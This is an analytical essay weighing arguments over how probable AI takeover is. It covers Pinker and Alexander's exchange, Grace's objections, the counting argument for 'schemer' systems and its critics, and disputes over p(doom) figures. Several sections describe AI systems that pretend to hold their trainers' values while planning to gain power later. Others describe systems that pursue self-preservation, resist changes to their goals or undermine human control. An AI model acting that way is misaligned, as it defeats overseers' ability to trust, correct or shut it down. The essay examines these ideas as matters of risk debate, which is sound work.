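Alexander responds to the claim that intelligence is a collection of separate skills by arguing that the skills are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and across primate species. The AI systems that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either.

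Alexander has the stronger argument here, but his evidence doesn't address the other limit Pinker mentioned, the need to observe and experiment. A system that reasons brilliantly about a new drug must still wait to see what the drug does to patients. Grace raises a similar doubt when she asks how much "headroom" there is above human performance. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and AI systems probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. Even if she is right, greater ability would only meet the basic case's condition that superhuman AI arrives, and wouldn't show that such systems would want to take over.

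Pinker has long mocked the idea that AIs would want to take over. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes his phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" and complains that he hasn't understood the other side. The usual argument relies instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final aim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives self-preservation as an example: a system that no longer exists can't achieve anything, so whatever its purpose, it has a reason to keep itself running. It has similar reasons to resist changes to its goals and to acquire resources.

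Grace's objection is better than Pinker's because she grants all this. She would like some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe would help a little, but taking over the universe is so expensive and difficult that it is never the best way to get romance or almost anything else a person wants. Whether it would be the best way for an AI system depends on how much easier takeover is for the system than for her. This objection undercuts the basic case, but it gets weaker as AI systems become more capable relative to people.

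*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of both letters, includes two further points from the exchange. Pinker takes comfort from AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. Pinker's point is a rebutting one, since a system that would die without human workers has a reason to keep them alive. But it applies only while the dependence lasts, so it lowers the probability of takeover in the next few years much more than the probability that takeover ever happens. Robbins also quotes Pinker's description of estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points", which is an objection to giving any number, including a low one.

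In a 2023 email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Steven Pinker criticised the method of people worried about AI, saying they started with a couple of assumptions and added one dubious step after another until they had left experience behind. Hanania published the exchange as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) and wrote that his own view was not far from Pinker's.

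Pinker is right that doubts about successive steps multiply, and Alexander's reply about GPT models is short partly because it covers only the first step. But the weakness of a chain of reasoning is another undercutting defeater. Pinker comes closer to a rebuttal when he says that such reasoning ignores the "messy and unanticipatable nuisances" of the real world. Those nuisances could wreck an AI system's plan for taking over, though they could also wreck people's plans for controlling AI systems.

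### How goal-directed, and how wrong?

Grace's objections are more precise than Pinker's, and she begins with what "goal-directed" means. One clear meaning is utility maximization, in which a system gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such a system has some reason to control anything that could raise its score, which for many goals means everything.

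No physical system can be a perfect utility maximizer, because the calculations are too hard. Real systems are what Grace calls pseudo-agents, and they vary widely. A thermostat is one, and so would be a system that kept a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a vast mining empire. Grace also imagines a machine between these extremes, which tidies a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy houses, but it would have no tendency to look for strange new ways of doing so or to make itself more single-minded.

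The basic case depends on commercial pressure producing systems near the mining-empire end of this range, but Grace thinks the pressure might stop well short of that. If systems close to utility maximizers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly off, customers will notice smaller cases of this damage and buy tamer systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concedes that companies would still make systems more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

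The ambiguity in "goal-directed" undercuts the basic case. The point about customers goes further and mildly rebuts it by giving a reason to expect tamer systems. That argument has weakened since 2022, when Grace could imagine a market mainly for systems such as GPT and DALL-E that turn an input into an output. Developers now deliberately train agents, although that doesn't show that the agents are close to utility maximizers.

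Grace's second objection concerns how far an AI system's values would have to be from human values to be dangerous. People's values differ, so "human values" cover a range, and the basic case can't rest on the claim that nobody can align AI perfectly. It must show that the distance between human values and the system's values, which she calls *d*, will be large enough to be dangerous, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

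Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. He thought that if a designer left boredom out of a list of human values, the resulting system might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI systems that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. Someone listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. If a system learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

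This is evidence that *d* could be small, so it partly rebuts the premise about bad goals. But as one of Grace's readers pointed out, values are much harder to check than faces, which a person can check by looking. Grace also acknowledges that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Then *d* could be any size, however good the imitation. So her comparison with faces is reassuring only if such pretence is unlikely.

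Grace also tests the basic case by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning they should destroy humanity, but people generally don't expect them to. Supporters of the basic case can answer that the people who make up corporations restrain them, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough to destroy humanity, but they must then add those differences as premises and defend them. Like most arguments of the form "this proves too much", the comparison undercuts the basic case by showing that something is missing from it, but doesn't show that the gap can't be filled.

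### Counting possible schemers

Safety researchers call a system that pretends in this way a schemer, meaning that it behaves well to gain people's trust while planning to gain power later. In a report, Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting schemers. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

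Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, explains the reasoning in a memo. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. A network that does well on new examples has to compute something fairly specific, while one that does well only on the examples it has seen can do anything at all elsewhere. There are far more ways to do the second, so by the counting argument networks should almost always memorize their examples and learn nothing general.

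Counting the possible outcomes of training is a poor way to predict its results. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers, and the network saw 992 of them. There are about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 ways to answer all the questions while getting those 992 right. If training picked one of these at random, the network would get roughly one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right, because each has 19,999 possible answers. Real networks learn to add, so training evidently doesn't pick at random.

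Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, replied that he agreed about functions, meaning complete sets of answers, but his own arguments had always counted something else. One possibility was the settings of a network's internal numbers. Many different settings can produce the same answers, so the two counts can differ greatly. Turner acknowledges some evidence that the share of settings that produce a given behaviour approximates how often training produces it. But he says Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to make the argument work.

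Belrose and Pope's objection is entirely undercutting, and Turner presents it that way. He writes that he is not offering a positive case that alignment is easy, and that the objection doesn't prove scheming impossible. His complaint about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential book on AI risk, is also undercutting. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, typically creates a system that seeks to maximize its reward. Turner answers that reward is a signal that controls how strongly training changes the network, and that a system trained with it need not want it. This removes one reason for expecting AI systems to pursue reward at people's expense, without giving a reason to think they won't. Turner also grants that humans, whose brains learn from something like reward, often come to care about things close to it.

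The memo also has a narrow scope. Turner takes GPT-4 as his example of a successful system and excludes cases where developers purposely train an AI to act autonomously. Christiano is worried about those cases, since he thinks training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control.

Turner nevertheless writes that once a person undoes the effect of the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets". That follows for anyone who thought scheming unlikely until the counting argument changed their mind. Someone who gave it a 40% probability before hearing the argument, perhaps because people often behave well to get promoted, would go back to 40%.

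### The burden of proof

Turner considers the question settled until somebody produces a valid version of the counting argument. Like many sceptics, Turner puts the burden of proof on those who expect schemers. People who worry about takeover put it on developers, who they think should show that a system is safe before building it.

Both rules are used elsewhere. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who thinks the defendant 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, without changing her estimate. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, even if most products of that kind would turn out to be harmless. Societies choose between such rules by asking which mistake would be worse. Turner is mainly concerned with laws, and he reasonably says that legislators shouldn't act on bad arguments. But a rule about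 who must argue first doesn't determine how likely a claim is to be true.

A sceptic might reply that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is true if "extraordinary" means having a very low starting probability, since only a very large likelihood ratio can make such a claim believable. But the saying doesn't help someone who isn't sure whether the starting probability of AI takeover is that low.

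### Arguments that AI is safe

A sceptic could avoid the question of starting probabilities by finding a good argument that takeover won't happen. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments popular in the media against worrying about existential risk from AI (meaning human extinction) and found weaknesses in all of them.

Two of the three arguments have little to do with probability. One, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is doing now. One of their sources for it is David Thorstad, a philosopher who also writes a blog series, "Exaggerating the Risks", arguing that published estimates of existential risk are higher than their support warrants. Those posts undercut the estimates, but the Distraction Argument neither undercuts nor rebuts them, because a danger can be both real and distracting.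 Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the distraction is happening. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk.

The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and greed, so people should work on those failings and don't need to study AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may be unable to tell which failings matter without studying how a takeover could happen. They add that if every harmful decision counts as a human failing, the argument applies to all technology and doesn't help people deal with any of it.

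Only the third, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, would rebut the basic case if it worked. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, automate the economy that supplies it and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at any of these points. Pinker's advice in *Enlightenment Now* about an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked if people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.

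Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly useless, because a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and prepare for attempts to shut it down. Much of that follows from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything, including persuasion. The argument wouldn't apply to a system only somewhat more capable than people. They have a stronger reply to the proposal that people not build a superintelligence, which is that people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and all refrain from building it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development, and no leading company joined.

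These criticisms are also undercutting. If people can't rely on the checkpoints, they lose a reason to expect safety without gaining one to expect takeover. A sceptic who never relied on the checkpoints can therefore accept all of the criticisms and keep her estimate of a 0.5% chance of takeover.

### What the low figure depends on

The woman was right to go back to drinking from the reservoir, because people almost never poison reservoirs and she had no other sign that anyone had poisoned this one. If she had seen dead fish along the bank, learning that the laboratory report had been misread wouldn't have been enough to reassure her.

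The table shows how much each condition matters. In every entry, the reader has completely rejected the basic case, so it contributes nothing. The columns differ in how strongly another, independent piece of evidence points towards takeover.

| Starting probability | No other support | Other support with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Other support with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
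| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |

Sceptics who expect the probability to return to almost nothing are in the top left-hand corner. Pinker's letters and the technical objections are mostly reasons for being in the left-hand column, though they rebut only the particular arguments they address. They give a reader much less reason to be in the top row. The fact that no entity has ever destroyed the world is a reason for starting low, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no entity more capable than humans has ever existed either.

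Some of the critics themselves see other reasons to worry about AI takeover. Turner still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large-scale projects, competition pushing companies to automate their decisions, governments misusing AI, and power collecting in opaque automated systems and in the hands of their owners. Some of these would be disasters but not AI takeovers. Others could lead to a takeover even if no system ever schemed by accident. He quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who expects an AI system to try to take over the world because someone will deliberately build it to, which could happen whether or not the counting argument is flawed.

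## The case that uncertainty leaves a substantial probability

A friend tells a woman that the mushroom she has picked is a death cap, because it has white gills. She checks and finds that many edible mushrooms have white gills too. Her friend's argument has failed, but she would be foolish to eat the mushroom, because she still doesn't know what it is. Unlike the woman at the reservoir, she has no reason to think the danger is rare.

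Some people who reject the basic case think AI is more like the mushroom. A 0.5% probability of takeover means being 99.5% confident that none will happen, and they ask what could justify that much confidence about machines nobody has built. If we can't predict how AI will go, they argue, we shouldn't be so sure it will go well. On this view, a person who finds no good argument in either direction should keep a substantial probability of takeover, perhaps 10% or 20%, until she finds a reason to lower it.

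### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander argued about this in 2023. Cowen's essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March and was reprinted in The Free Press in May. He wrote that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, that AI is about to bring it, and that nobody can say where it will lead. Nobody had any real idea what the printing press would do when it was new, and he thinks people today are no better at predicting the effects of AI. So when someone predicts a high existential risk, he doesn't argue on their terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely and human extinction is one distant possibility among many.

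He also argues that the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the danger is real. This is because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society would hold together through great changes.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that the long period of stability is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option and people might as well get something in return. He concludes that society should go ahead with AI, though he supports work on alignment and has funded some.

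Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The safe uncertainty fallacy is his name for reasoning that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what to expect.

Alexander considered three stronger versions of Cowen's argument. First, Cowen may have meant that things very rarely kill humanity, so the probability should stay very low until someone gives a strong argument for raising it. Alexander replied that there is no track record for alien starships or for AI systems more capable than people. He said one could cite about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture that failed to kill everyone, or about a dozen times in human evolution when a more intelligent species succeeded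 a less intelligent one, wiping it out every time. His account of prehistory is rough, but anyone who prefers one of these comparisons needs a reason.

Cowen might instead have meant that the future could go in a hundred ways and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander wrote that this method would let him lower his estimate of the danger from the alien starship just by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as converting people to their religion or buying uranium. Finally, Cowen might have been treating a danger as having zero probability until someone proved it. Alexander compared this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people before anyone had studied whether it could.

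Alexander was right about the fallacy, but "it'll be fine" is his paraphrase, and much of Cowen's essay is about whether to go ahead, not how likely disaster is. Cowen is easier to criticize where he does make a forecast. He wrote that he expected the good from the new technology to "considerably outweigh the bad", but if nobody can predict such things, neither can he. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* also pointed out that Cowen's examples are about the long-term effects of a technology on society, whereas engineers can often tell in advance that a particular reactor design might melt down. Some arguments for AI takeover are closer to the engineers' prediction.

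However, Alexander quoted Cowen's psychological argument without answering it. If people can easily invent frightening stories about AI whether or not it is dangerous, those stories should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability of AI takeover.

The same dispute came up again in the autumn of 2026, when the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said in a video for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build machines smarter than people. If anyone could, she argued, they would have built them already. She concluded that there was "no rational basis for concern". Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replied that her argument would apply to every technology that doesn't yet exist. Nuclear power was once such a technology. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the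 idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Häggström's example shows that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will build it soon. He chose the example with hindsight, though, and it doesn't show that the technologies experts dismiss usually arrive. Hattiangadi may well have undercut the claim that smarter-than-human AI is likely by 2030, but to support her conclusion she needs a reason to think it is unlikely by then.

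### Are bloxors greeblic?

In his reply to Cowen, Alexander wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense claim that bloxors are greeblic, should give it a probability of 50%. By this rule, anyone who gives another figure is relying on something besides uncertainty and should say what it is.

The obvious objection is that this would make any wild claim likely. Someone with no idea what AI will do to the Moon would have to give a 50% probability to AI turning the whole Moon purple. But they would also have to give 50% to green and 50% to orange, which adds up to 150%.

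Alexander answered this objection in two ways. One answer is in a post for paying subscribers, which members of the forum The Motte discussed in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024*. One member reported that Alexander said people should be neutral only about elementary claims, not compound ones such as "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". Another member asked how anyone could tell that a claim was elementary without understanding its words. The answer also helps little with AI takeover, which is a compound claim. A person who gave a 50% chance to the arrival of superhuman AI, and 50% to takeover if it arrives, would give takeover a 25% chance.

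Alexander gave a better answer in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He wrote that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that this sounds absurd only because everyone knows a good deal. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a long time, which alone should give them a low starting probability. But they also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so they can't treat it as a typical technology. He put the probability that AI kills all humans by 2100 at 20%. In his earlier reply to Cowen, he had put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%.

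This answers the purple Moon example, since people know plenty about the Moon, but accepting it means conceding a lot to Cowen. If what people know about technology supports a low starting probability, then Alexander's 20% must come from his reasons for thinking that AI is unlike a nutcracker. Someone who finds those reasons weak can't get to 20% by appealing to uncertainty.

### Counting outcomes

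Alexander's rule is a case of the principle of indifference, under which someone who has no more reason to expect one possibility than another gives them equal probabilities. The principle works well for an ordinary die, where each of the six faces gets one sixth, but the probability it gives for AI takeover depends on how the person divides up the possibilities.

| Possible outcomes, each given the same probability | Probability of takeover |
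|---|---|
| Takeover; no takeover | 50% |
| Takeover; nobody builds superhuman AI; people build it and keep control; people build it and willingly hand over control | 25% |
| Sudden takeover; slow takeover; the same three outcomes without takeover | 40% |

Someone who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to prefer one row to another. Alexander himself criticized this kind of counting. He said that inventing more outcomes for the starship couldn't make it safer, and that the outcomes on such a list aren't equally specific or equally likely. "Takeover" and "no takeover" aren't either, so his criticism applies to 50% as much as to 1%.

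The principle can also turn ignorance into certainty. Suppose a woman has no idea whether AI takeover will happen by 2030, so she gives it a probability of 50%. She has no idea whether it will happen by 2100 either, so she gives that 50% too. But any takeover by 2030 is also a takeover by 2100, so her answers leave no probability for a takeover that first happens between 2030 and 2100. This means she must be certain that if people still have control in 2030, they will keep it until 2100.

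A member of The Motte made a similar point with bloxors. If each of 100 bloxors independently has a 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that 70 or more are greeblic is about 0.004%. This implies near certainty that fewer than 70 are greeblic, even though nobody has heard of bloxors. Another member replied that one could instead be uncertain about the proportion that are greeblic. If every number of greeblic bloxors from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, but the chance that 70 or more are rises to about 31%. Both methods are ways of being neutral, but the probabilities they give differ by a factor of nearly 8,000.

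The mushroom picker has the same problem if she relies only on her ignorance. She gets a 50% chance that her mushroom is deadly if she splits the probability evenly between "deadly" and "not deadly", but 25% if she splits it evenly among "deadly", "sickening", "tasteless" and "delicious". She needs information about the wood. If a tenth of the mushrooms there are deadly, and she has no reason to think hers is unusual, she should put the chance at 10%.

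A symmetry can sometimes take the place of such information. *Probability is in the Mind* describes a coin that someone knows to be biased, without knowing which way or how strongly. She can reasonably give heads 50%, because everything she knows about heads is equally true of tails. "AI takes over" and "AI doesn't take over" aren't interchangeable in that way.

Saying that nobody knows whether AI will take over gives no reason for a probability of 0.5% or 20%. To get from uncertainty to a probability, a person needs something more, such as a record of similar cases, a symmetry between the outcomes, or some understanding of how AI systems come to behave as they do. She could also give a range instead of a single figure.

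### When self-doubt doesn't help

A person might add a view about what happens when nobody knows what they are doing. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco 2023) distinguishes two kinds of situation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can do.) Flying is a default-success situation, because after decades of engineering a crash usually requires several independent failures at once. Writing an unfamiliar kind of computer program is a default-failure situation. The program usually fails the first time, and fixing one bug isn't enough because the next can still crash it.

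Langosco imagines an argument between Alice and Bob. Alice gives a high probability of doom, by which Langosco means takeover or extinction. She says that nobody knows how to control an AI system smarter than people, or how to persuade everyone not to build one, and that every plausible story she can think of ends in takeover. Bob replies that she is overconfident, and that her probability should be much lower once she accounts for how bad people are at predicting new technology. Langosco had seen Bob's argument used to lower estimates from 10% to 0.5% and from 90% to 10%.

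Langosco thinks Alice can accept everything Bob says about prediction without becoming much more hopeful. Similarly, someone in charge of a company's software security who thinks the system is almost certainly insecure gets no comfort from hearing that she doesn't fully understand it, because her lack of understanding probably means the system is less secure than she thought.

The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments shows what Alice and Bob disagree about. Suppose Alice's understanding of AI implies a 99% probability of takeover, and she thinks there is an even chance that her understanding is wrong. If takeover would still be 90% likely in that case, her total is

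0.99 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.945, or 94.5%.

If takeover would be only 1% likely, her total is 50%. She is equally humble in both cases, so the difference comes from how likely takeover is if she is wrong, which Bob hasn't addressed.

Langosco thinks Bob should offer concrete reasons for hope, for example that governments will probably agree not to build such systems for forty years, and that researchers will solve alignment in the meantime. Doubt can lower Alice's figure if it comes with reasons like these. Langosco considers it reasonable, for instance, for a researcher who starts at 99% to come down to 90% after thinking of surprises that could help, such as regulation that delays AI by ten years or faster progress in understanding how AI systems work. None of these surprises is likely, but together they are likely enough to lower her estimate by that much.

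Langosco also claims that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 10%, because both are far above the usual risk of extinction from a new technology, which is close to zero. Whether this is true depends on how close to zero one starts. If Alice starts at 0.1%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 to reach 10% and a further ratio of 81 to reach 90%, so the second step is nearly as hard as the first. If she started at one in a million, the second step would be much easier than the first.

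The more serious objection came from readers of the post. One couldn't see how to get default failure without a model of what AI will be like, which is exactly what sceptics dispute. Langosco agreed that nobody should treat AI as a default-failure case without reasons, and that the post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic that doom is likely. Another reader compared AI to a hypothetical bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. In this analogy, sceptics doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would explode, rather than hoping the bomb will be easy to defuse.

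An unpersuaded reader's doubts are usually of this second kind. She isn't sure that AI systems will have the kind of goals the basic case requires, and if they don't, there is much less reason to expect failure by default. So she can't adopt Alice's 90% just because doubt needn't be reassuring. But she can use Langosco's argument against anyone who says that the difficulty of prediction should lower her estimate to 0.5%.

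### Allowing that one may be wrong

The philosopher Dan Williams defends a more modest conclusion in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, whose supporters expect AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. They expect this to quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence to transform the world soon after it arrives.

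Williams leans towards what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human minds can do something no machine could ever do. But she doubts that change will be as fast or as large as supporters of the superintelligence perspective predict, partly because such extraordinary things rarely happen. Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics.

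He knows of no decisive argument for this scepticism. He therefore thinks sceptics must accept that the "crazy AI people", as he affectionately calls them, might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Taking that possibility seriously can change a low probability a great deal. Suppose a sceptic thinks takeover is 0.5% likely if her own view of AI is right, but would be 20% likely if the superintelligence perspective were right. If she gives her own view a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance, her total is

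0.005 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0245, or about 2.5%.

That is about five times the figure her own view gives. To keep her total below 1%, she would have to give the superintelligence perspective less than about a 2.6% chance of being right. This is probably the best form of the case for keeping a substantial probability, because a sceptic has to be confident enough in her argument to nearly rule out the alternative, not just find it convincing.

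The 20% in this example is a separate judgement, since someone could accept the whole superintelligence perspective and still expect people to keep control.

The lack of a decisive argument doesn't rule out a figure far below 10% either. Nobody can prove that a particular lottery ticket will lose, but its chance of winning may still be one in ten million. The superintelligence perspective deserves a much higher probability than that only if there is evidence for it. Williams thinks there is, citing the rapid progress of AI systems and the fact that many well-informed people, some with good forecasting records, take the perspective seriously. A sceptic who is unimpressed by this evidence can agree with him that she might be wrong and still give a very low probability.

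Williams adds that the strongest sceptical arguments are about speed and scale, and don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. A reader who accepts only that superintelligence will arrive thirty years later than its forecasters expect should greatly lower her probability of takeover by 2030. She has much less reason to lower it for 2100, unless she also expects people to use the extra time to learn how to control such systems.

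## The case against giving a single number

The sceptic in the last example reached 2.5% partly by giving the superintelligence perspective a 10% chance of being right. She had no record or calculation behind that 10%, and if she had chosen 1% or 40%, nobody could have shown that she was mistaken. Some people conclude that she should never have done the calculation, and that the honest answer is a wide range or no number at all.

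### Where a probability could come from

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this case about human extinction and government policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before doing anything, and they want people to do the same with AI. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts them, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, and that a number alone doesn't provide one.

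A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. In car insurance, the choice of class might change the answer by only about 20%, but in politics it matters more. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, notes that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

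A well-tested theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid ruin civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy harvests. There is no theory like this for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this approach much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the resulting estimate has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

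That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can earn people's trust with a good record on ordinary questions while habitually exaggerating remote dangers. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event. Another, G, knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, G overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. If F and G answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy.

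The number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, a similar calculation would give about a hundred thousand questions, about a thousand of them on events with a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds, because nobody has a thousand settled questions about dangers that resemble AI takeover.

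The suspicion that the scoring pushes forecasters towards high figures is less convincing. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best to report a figure near the top. But suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 10%. Her own probability is then the average, about 5%, and reporting it earns her the best expected score, so the scoring doesn't push her above what she believes.

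Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions when nobody can forecast such things, and whether the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. They have no good answer to the first question, because the claim that restrictions would raise the risk is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class.

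### The argument over Hubinger's figure

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, revived the dispute in September 2026 when he said that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called figures like his "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that combining many people's figures only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Gold (2026), a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people who hear 10% from someone in Hubinger's position assume he has the expertise and evidence to support it. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold wants researchers to warn people and explain what could go wrong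 without attaching a number.

The figure also changed as people repeated it. Hubinger's ten years end in 2036, but Shendruk restated his estimate as the chance of destruction by 2030, and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same date. If the risk were steady, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over the first four. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports that Hubinger once put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. He may not have changed his mind, because existential risk includes more than extinction and the 80% figure had no ten-year limit.

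The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks the difficulty is the kind of event being forecast. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work if the event is everyone's death. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. Those forecasts can be checked, but they bear on takeover only if small disasters and takeovers have similar causes. Several years without a small disaster would be weak evidence against takeover by a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

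Harford also doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never considered that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of takeover was 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for a sudden coup or a slow loss of control.

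The forum post *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends a modest use of the numbers to start conversations. If one person says 1% and another says 80%, they can ask each other why. Its author gives a figure of about 80% and admits to being badly calibrated on such things, but thinks that hardly matters for this purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that supports the idea, although they use it to show that numbers communicate badly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Nobody would have noticed this disagreement if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number.

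### What a percentage claims

Scott Alexander replies to such critics that a probability doesn't tell anyone how much the speaker knows. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin with an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose two sets of outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in both cases, although a person knows a lot about the coin and almost nothing about the process. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

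Alexander also thinks words are worse than numbers. Two experts could both call a human landing on Mars by 2050 "unlikely" when one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 25%, though a space agency might plan differently for each.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They object to basing policy on these particular probabilities, not to the principle of putting a probability on a unique event. Their remaining disagreement with him is over how listeners will interpret a number.

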